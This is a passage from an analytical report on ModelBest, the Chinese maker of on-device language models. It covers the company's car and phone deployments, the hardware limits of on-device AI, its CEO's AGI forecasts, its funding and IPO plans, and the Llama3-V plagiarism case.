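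雁秋 reported in July that SuperMate would be in more than 300,000 cars by the end of 2026. If so, Li dated the first year of deployment early, since nearly all of those cars would get it in 2026. A BAAI report of 19 July describes 2026 as the year edge AI moved from proof of concept to deployment at scale, according to 中金在线's *面壁智能领跑端侧 AI 落地，《端侧智能2026：规模化落地元年》报告发布* (2026). The dates differ because Li counted from the first deliveries, while BAAI counted from widespread use. BAAI has some connection to ModelBest, as it backed the 2020 project in which Zeng helped build CPM-1.

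### What holds devices back

When reporters asked Li why users had noticed so little of this, he said the biggest constraint was combining models with chips, particularly memory and bandwidth. Bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data out of memory. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses, so slow memory makes a large model slow even on a fast processor. In the laptop article's example, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter requires the chip to read about 40 gigabytes per token. The 2024 MacBook Pro moves 546 gigabytes a second, so it can't exceed about 13 tokens a second, and in practice it produces 8 to 12.

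A smaller model eases this, and so would a different kind of chip. Li said several Chinese companies were having their first compute-in-memory chips made. These chips do calculations where the parameters are stored, so they move less data. He expects many more edge products once the chips arrive. He thinks model companies may even make their own chips, though he called that a distant prospect.

Phones have the added problem of power and heat. Li told 黄海 that a car has a large battery and room for cooling, but a phone has neither. A company can subsidise cloud computing to win customers, but Zeng told 雁秋 that "you can't subsidise an ice block" when a phone overheats.

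智东西 lists safety certification, the long service life of car chips and compatibility with the rest of the cockpit software as other challenges in cars. Lei Shengtao, ModelBest's president, said carmakers also ask why a large model needs 0.8 seconds to recognise something that an older, specialised vision program could recognise in 0.5 seconds. For a single narrow task, the older program may remain the better choice. Li's argument depends on one edge model taking over many such tasks.

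### Digital world, physical world

Li assigns the digital world to cloud models and the physical world to edge models because, he said in April, a device that has to perceive, respond to and change its surroundings needs its intelligence on board. In a car, ModelBest has the edge model handle everything inside the vehicle, including private data and the controls, with delays of at most a tenth of a second. The cloud model handles outside information such as restaurants, weather and traffic. Li compared the edge model to the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and the cloud model to the part of the brain that thinks deeply.

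In June he made a similar argument about phones, using cloud gaming as his example. Games that run in a data centre and stream to the player have never really caught on, partly because players can't tolerate unexpected stutters. Li thinks people will be just as impatient with an assistant that operates their phone.

The argument about speed is convincing, but it doesn't quite support a split between the digital and physical worlds. Most of what people do on a phone is digital, such as messages, bookings and documents, and Li wants edge models there too. A farm robot that waters crops works in the physical world but could easily wait several seconds for a data centre. The choice between device and cloud depends on whether a task is urgent or private and whether the connection is reliable. These factors often favour the device for physical tasks, so Li's division is a decent rule of thumb.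 Personal agents will probably fall on both sides of it anyway. Li suggests that the device should keep track of the context and do the frequent reasoning, and leave the rest to the cloud.

### AGI on devices

In July 2026, Li told 黄海 that he expected AGI to run on devices between mid-2029 and mid-2031. He expects it to run in the cloud first, partly because fitting a model to each manufacturer's hardware and chips takes time.

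Li gave no date for AGI in data centres, but his other claims suggest one. MiniCPM5-1B matched GPT-4o's benchmark average two years after GPT-4o came out. Under the densing law, shrinking a model from 1 trillion parameters to 8 billion would take about as long, since it requires seven halvings, or just over two years. If AGI followed the same pattern, it would have to appear in data centres between mid-2027 and mid-2029 to reach devices when Li expects. This is an inference from Li's numbers, and he may not accept it. It also assumes that small models could achieve AGI as easily as they match a larger model's benchmark average, which the gaps in MiniCPM5-1B's results give reason to doubt.

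Li did not define AGI. The closest thing to a definition is in the August 2026 staff letter, which 智东西 published in full. The founders write that the densing law leads towards models that match or exceed human intelligence in the real world on less than 30 watts, about what a human brain uses. They expect the law to hold for a long time and to speed up as models help improve themselves.

Thirty watts would suit a car, a robot or a laptop, but it would drain a typical phone battery, which stores about 19 watt-hours, in under 40 minutes, and the phone might overheat before then. So either the founders are mainly targeting larger machines, or AGI on a phone will need several times less power than a brain uses.

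The letter also divides general intelligence into three tiers: superintelligence, cloud intelligence and edge intelligence. The founders model this on computing, which split into supercomputers, cloud data centres and personal devices. To support their "main battlefield" prediction, they say the world's devices together have more than ten times the computing power of its data centres. But that power is spread over billions of devices, most of them idle at any moment, and is hard to combine to run one very capable model, so the total is better evidence of how many people edge AI could reach than of how intelligent it could become.

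The three tiers help make sense of the AGI forecast. If superintelligence stays in the largest machines, AGI on devices means reaching some threshold of general ability, not catching up with the best AI. But the founders want more from the edge than Li's comparison with the cerebellum implied in April. They describe an "embodied brain" on the device that can complete complex tasks by itself, and machines that keep making decisions when the network fails.

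### Agents and risk

Li was much more cautious in June about the agents that exist now. Asked whether their main problem was cost, stability, memory or permissions, he said there were problems everywhere, though he thought they were improving fast. He said many uses were already practical, and that ModelBest's agents had been assisting judges since 2024. He considered it unrealistic to hope that an agent would need no supervision, finish everything perfectly and take full responsibility for the result.

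MiniCPM5-2B's results support his caution. It scored 97% on a test of telecoms customer service but 21% on a related test set in a bank. On real work tasks, it scored 831 points against a human baseline that Artificial Analysis sets at 1,000. Under the usual rating formula, this means its work would be preferred to a person's about 27% of the time. That is remarkable for a model that fits on a phone, but the model is still far from reliable enough to work unsupervised as an agent.

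Li says more about privacy than about other hazards, and he appears not to have discussed dangers from AGI itself in these interviews or the letter.

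## How does Li expect ModelBest to compete with better-funded companies?

Li wants ModelBest to supply edge models to makers of phones, cars and other devices. He expects most phone makers to eventually stop building their own models, and he thinks ModelBest can win their business by keeping power use low and working closely with chip makers.

### How large is the gap in money?

Zhihu led ModelBest's first funding round in 2023, and the AI company Zhipu also invested, according to 杨亮's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026). Zhipu, another Tsinghua spin-off, is now a larger rival that owns part of ModelBest. In April 2024 Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, led a round worth hundreds of millions of yuan, TechNode reported. ModelBest raised a similar amount in May 2025, according to 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026). That December it raised tens of millions of US dollars, according to Pandaily's *ModelBest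 Raises Tens of Millions of Dollars to Advance Edge-Optimized Large Models* (2025).

ModelBest raised its largest sums in 2026. China Telecom's investment arm joined a round in February, and state funds, state-owned companies and carmakers joined another that closed on 15 July. 智东西 puts the total for the first half of the year at more than 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) and the company's valuation at more than 20 billion yuan. *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO* (李明明, 2026) attributes both figures to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

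Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS 2025 Revenue Surges 132%* (2026). That implies about 2.2 billion in 2024, when ModelBest was raising hundreds of millions. ModelBest is no longer poor by the standards of Chinese AI start-ups. Zhipu's January 2026 listing in Hong Kong raised HK$4.35 billion (about 3.8 billion yuan), according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, and ModelBest reportedly raised more than that in the first half of the year. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Huawei are still far richer, and they can pay for models out of their other businesses.

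Sales are harder to compare because ModelBest appears to have published neither its revenue nor its profit. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and lost 4.72 billion. MiniMax, another Chinese model company, had revenue of $79 million, according to Zhu in *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. If carmakers paid 1,000 yuan for each of the 300,000 cars due to have ModelBest's SuperMate assistant by the end of 2026, ModelBest would take in 300 million yuan, about two-fifths of Zhipu's 2025 revenue, though the real price could be much lower.

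ModelBest may not need much revenue to list its shares. On 11 August 2026 it registered with Beijing's securities regulator for pre-listing tutoring, in which an investment bank prepares a company for the stock market. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June the Shanghai Stock Exchange clarified how AI firms without "a certain scale of revenue" could list. Such a firm must have at least one large model in use at scale. ModelBest could be the first language-model developer to take this route on the exchange's STAR Market for technology companies, according to *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (Caixin Global, 2026). But *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (Gasgoo, 2026) notes that the company's filing does not name a market. A person close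 to the company told Caixin (财新网) that it planned to list by the end of the year.

Li owns 5.9% of ModelBest, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). At the reported valuation, his stake would be worth about 1.2 billion yuan.

### What ModelBest offers device makers

In June 2026, Li described ModelBest's role as "infrastructure" for edge models, according to 网易. The company would keep releasing models for developers, work directly with important high-volume device makers, and explore hardware of its own in new kinds of AI device.

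Li prefers business that ModelBest can repeat. In July he compared one-off projects to hunting and deployment at scale to planting crops, according to 雁秋. The August staff letter, as 智东西 reported it, calls for expanding proven cases in consumer electronics, manufacturing, education and law, among other fields. That is a wide range for one company, and Li himself told 黄海 that any single company has limited "bandwidth" for innovation.

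The strategy began with a field that larger companies had neglected. Zeng Guoyang, the chief technology officer, told 北京青年报 in August that ModelBest still had no direct competitor in edge models for cars, because Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were mainly offering carmakers cloud models. But other start-ups have noticed the opportunity. 中国电子报 (2026) describes StepFun, a Chinese model company, as specialising in edge AI. StepFun works with OPPO, Honor and ZTE on phones and with Geely, a ModelBest customer, on car cockpits. It has also launched its own phone.

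Li says he welcomes the newcomers. He told 黄海 that a company working alone in an industry may be driving against the traffic, and that more companies will find valuable uses faster. This is a decent argument that the market will grow, but it is no reason to think ModelBest will keep its share.

Li's technical argument is stronger. Asked why phone makers choose ModelBest, he pointed to how much ability it fits into small models, its work with chip companies and its experience in running models efficiently. He said its partnership with Qualcomm, which makes the main chips in many Android phones, had reached co-design. In co-design, engineers plan the model and the chip together, for example by choosing number formats that the chip can process quickly. According to Cheng Zi, ModelBest has also adapted its software to chips from MediaTek, Intel, Nvidia, AMD and others. A device maker that buys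 chips from several suppliers would otherwise have to repeat much of this work for each one.

ModelBest aims to use less power at the same quality, which Li called a huge competitive advantage. This is a sensible way for a small company to compete, since subsidies don't help with a phone's heat limits. But Li gave no measurements, and an efficient model can still drain a battery if it writes thousands of tokens before answering, as MiniCPM5-2B does. Low cost is a less secure selling point. In May 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro cloud model by 75%, according to 中国电子报. Each cut like this gives device makers less reason to move work off the cloud.

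### Will phone makers buy their models?

Li thinks phones may follow self-driving technology, where he estimates that 70% comes from outside suppliers and 30% is built in-house. He expects companies to try many approaches and then move to the most efficient one. A specialist can spread the cost of a model over many customers, so buying a model should become cheaper than building one.

In July Li offered this as a guess. A month later, *面壁智能启动IPO辅导* (郑敏芳, 2026) quoted a firmer version, in which outside suppliers "will" provide 70% of the edge AI market and phone makers that build everything themselves won't be the mainstream in the long run. It is unclear whether the 70% refers to phones sold, money spent or functions supplied.

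An early test came on 15 July 2026, when China's internet regulator announced that seven generative AI services for phones had completed registration. 黄海 and Cheng Zi give the services and the main suppliers:

| Registered service | Source of the model |
|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy AI | ModelBest (MiniCPM) |
| Apple Intelligence | Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu |
| Doubao on Nubia phones | ByteDance (Doubao) |
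| Huawei Xiaoyi | In-house |
| Xiaomi HyperAI | In-house |
| OPPO AndesGPT | In-house |
| vivo BlueLM | In-house |

Three of the seven use outside models, which is well short of 70%. Apple and Samsung are also unusual customers, because OpenAI and Google, their partners elsewhere, don't offer their models in mainland China. That gave both companies a strong reason to find a Chinese supplier. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, which didn't have this problem, all registered their own services. Xiaomi also stepped up work on its own MiMo models in 2026, which 郑敏芳 raises as a challenge to Li's forecast.

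But the list may understate how much phone makers buy. OPPO has registered a service under its own name and also works with StepFun, so an "in-house" assistant may contain other companies' technology. Li also expects the division of labour to take time.

A bigger weakness in his comparison with cars is that a large phone maker sells tens of millions of phones a year or more, far more than most carmakers sell cars, so it can spread the cost of an AI model over many more units. Outside companies may therefore end up supplying a smaller share of the models for phones than for cars, even if Li is right that few companies will build everything themselves.

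The Samsung deal is still a success for ModelBest. On 22 July Samsung launched the Galaxy Z Fold8 and Fold8 Ultra with AI features that use ModelBest's edge models, according to 雁秋. But Samsung also works with Google, and Cheng Zi noted just before the launch that nobody had disclosed ModelBest's exact role. Several Chinese reports call ModelBest the only large-model company to take part in the registrations with an edge model. That is hard to reconcile with Apple Intelligence's use of Qwen, unless the Qwen functions run mainly in the cloud.

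Registration might help an established supplier, because a phone maker short of time may well pay for a model that has already been through the process. A cloud service can filter a model's answers on the server and update the filter at any time, but text that a phone generates locally never reaches a server. Lei Shengtao, ModelBest's president, told 雁秋 that an edge model must therefore learn during its initial training what it should and shouldn't answer. He said ModelBest adds new capabilities to a stable, safe base, which should make later reviews more predictable.

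### Why give the models away?

Li calls open release a very efficient business model because it reaches potential customers cheaply. An engineer at a device maker can download MiniCPM, test it on the company's hardware and take the results to a manager before ModelBest spends anything on a sales visit. Li told reporters in June that this makes technical influence more likely to lead to commercial deals.

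Li acknowledged that releasing open models and tools helps ModelBest's competitors somewhat, but said the effect was not very substantial. He said the company's core strengths were still "below the waterline", like most of an iceberg. This is plausible for its work on chips, because a competitor that downloads a model doesn't also get the engineers who can make it run well on a new phone. It is less convincing for the models themselves, which a competitor can study or build on.

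The Llama3-V case tested Li's commitment to open release. On 29 May 2024 a team of Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images and text. They said they could train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V for only $500, according to TechNode. Internet users soon noticed that Llama3-V's structure and code closely matched those of ModelBest's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with some variables renamed. It also split text into tokens the same way, using special symbols that ModelBest had invented.

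The decisive evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts more than 2,200 years old, and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. ModelBest confirmed this on 2 June. Its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had trained their model to read them, but ModelBest had never advertised this ability. Copying the published code could not have produced the same result. The students would have needed either the unpublished training data or parameters already trained on it, and ModelBest had released the parameters.

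Li expressed regret and said that preventing a repeat shouldn't be difficult because it was mainly a matter of academic ethics, according to ECNS's *Model Best CEO calls for 'openness, cooperation, trust'following Stanford plagiary scandal* (2024). By 14 June, he was using the case to defend open release, telling a conference in Beijing that members of the open-source community had discovered and exposed the copying, which showed the value of having many participants. He also said that a few students had acted on their own and did not represent Stanford, according to Global Times' *Chinese CEO responds following plagiarism by Stanford AI team* (2024).

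Li was right that openness helped people catch the copying, since anyone could compare the two models. But the strongest proof depended on data that ModelBest had kept private. The case therefore supports ModelBest's policy of publishing its models but withholding some of what went into them. It offers little evidence about the commercial risk of openness, because a company could build on MiniCPM within the licence, give proper credit and still take ModelBest's customers.

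### Building on other companies' models

ModelBest also builds on other companies' models. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model that the students copied, was built on Meta's Llama 3. Developers often make a model that can process images by attaching an image-processing network to an existing language model, then training the two together. Unlike the students, ModelBest openly credited its source, including "Llama3" in the model's name, but most of the parameters began as Meta's. MiniCPM-V 4.6, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from May 2026 that runs on phones with 6 gigabytes of memory, builds on one of Alibaba's models.

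This complicates Li's claim that a small company can compete through efficiency. Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly twice as many tokens as ModelBest later used for MiniCPM4, and ModelBest got the resulting model for free. The students' $500 figure was an extreme example of the same accounting problem, because it left out everything that ModelBest and Meta had already spent. ModelBest trains its main text models itself, so it depends only partly on other companies' models. Using free models is also a sensible way for a small company to save money, as long as large companies keep releasing them.

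Li has said that a company needs to control the technology behind its basic capabilities. By that standard, relying on Alibaba is awkward. Alibaba can't take back a model ModelBest has already downloaded, but it could keep the next one private, and it already competes with ModelBest to supply phone makers.

Strong free models from Alibaba and Google also give those phone makers an alternative to MiniCPM. ModelBest may sometimes have the better small model, but by its own densing law such a lead lasts only a few months. ModelBest would have to keep setting records, or offer support and chip work valuable enough that customers stay when another company's model is slightly better.
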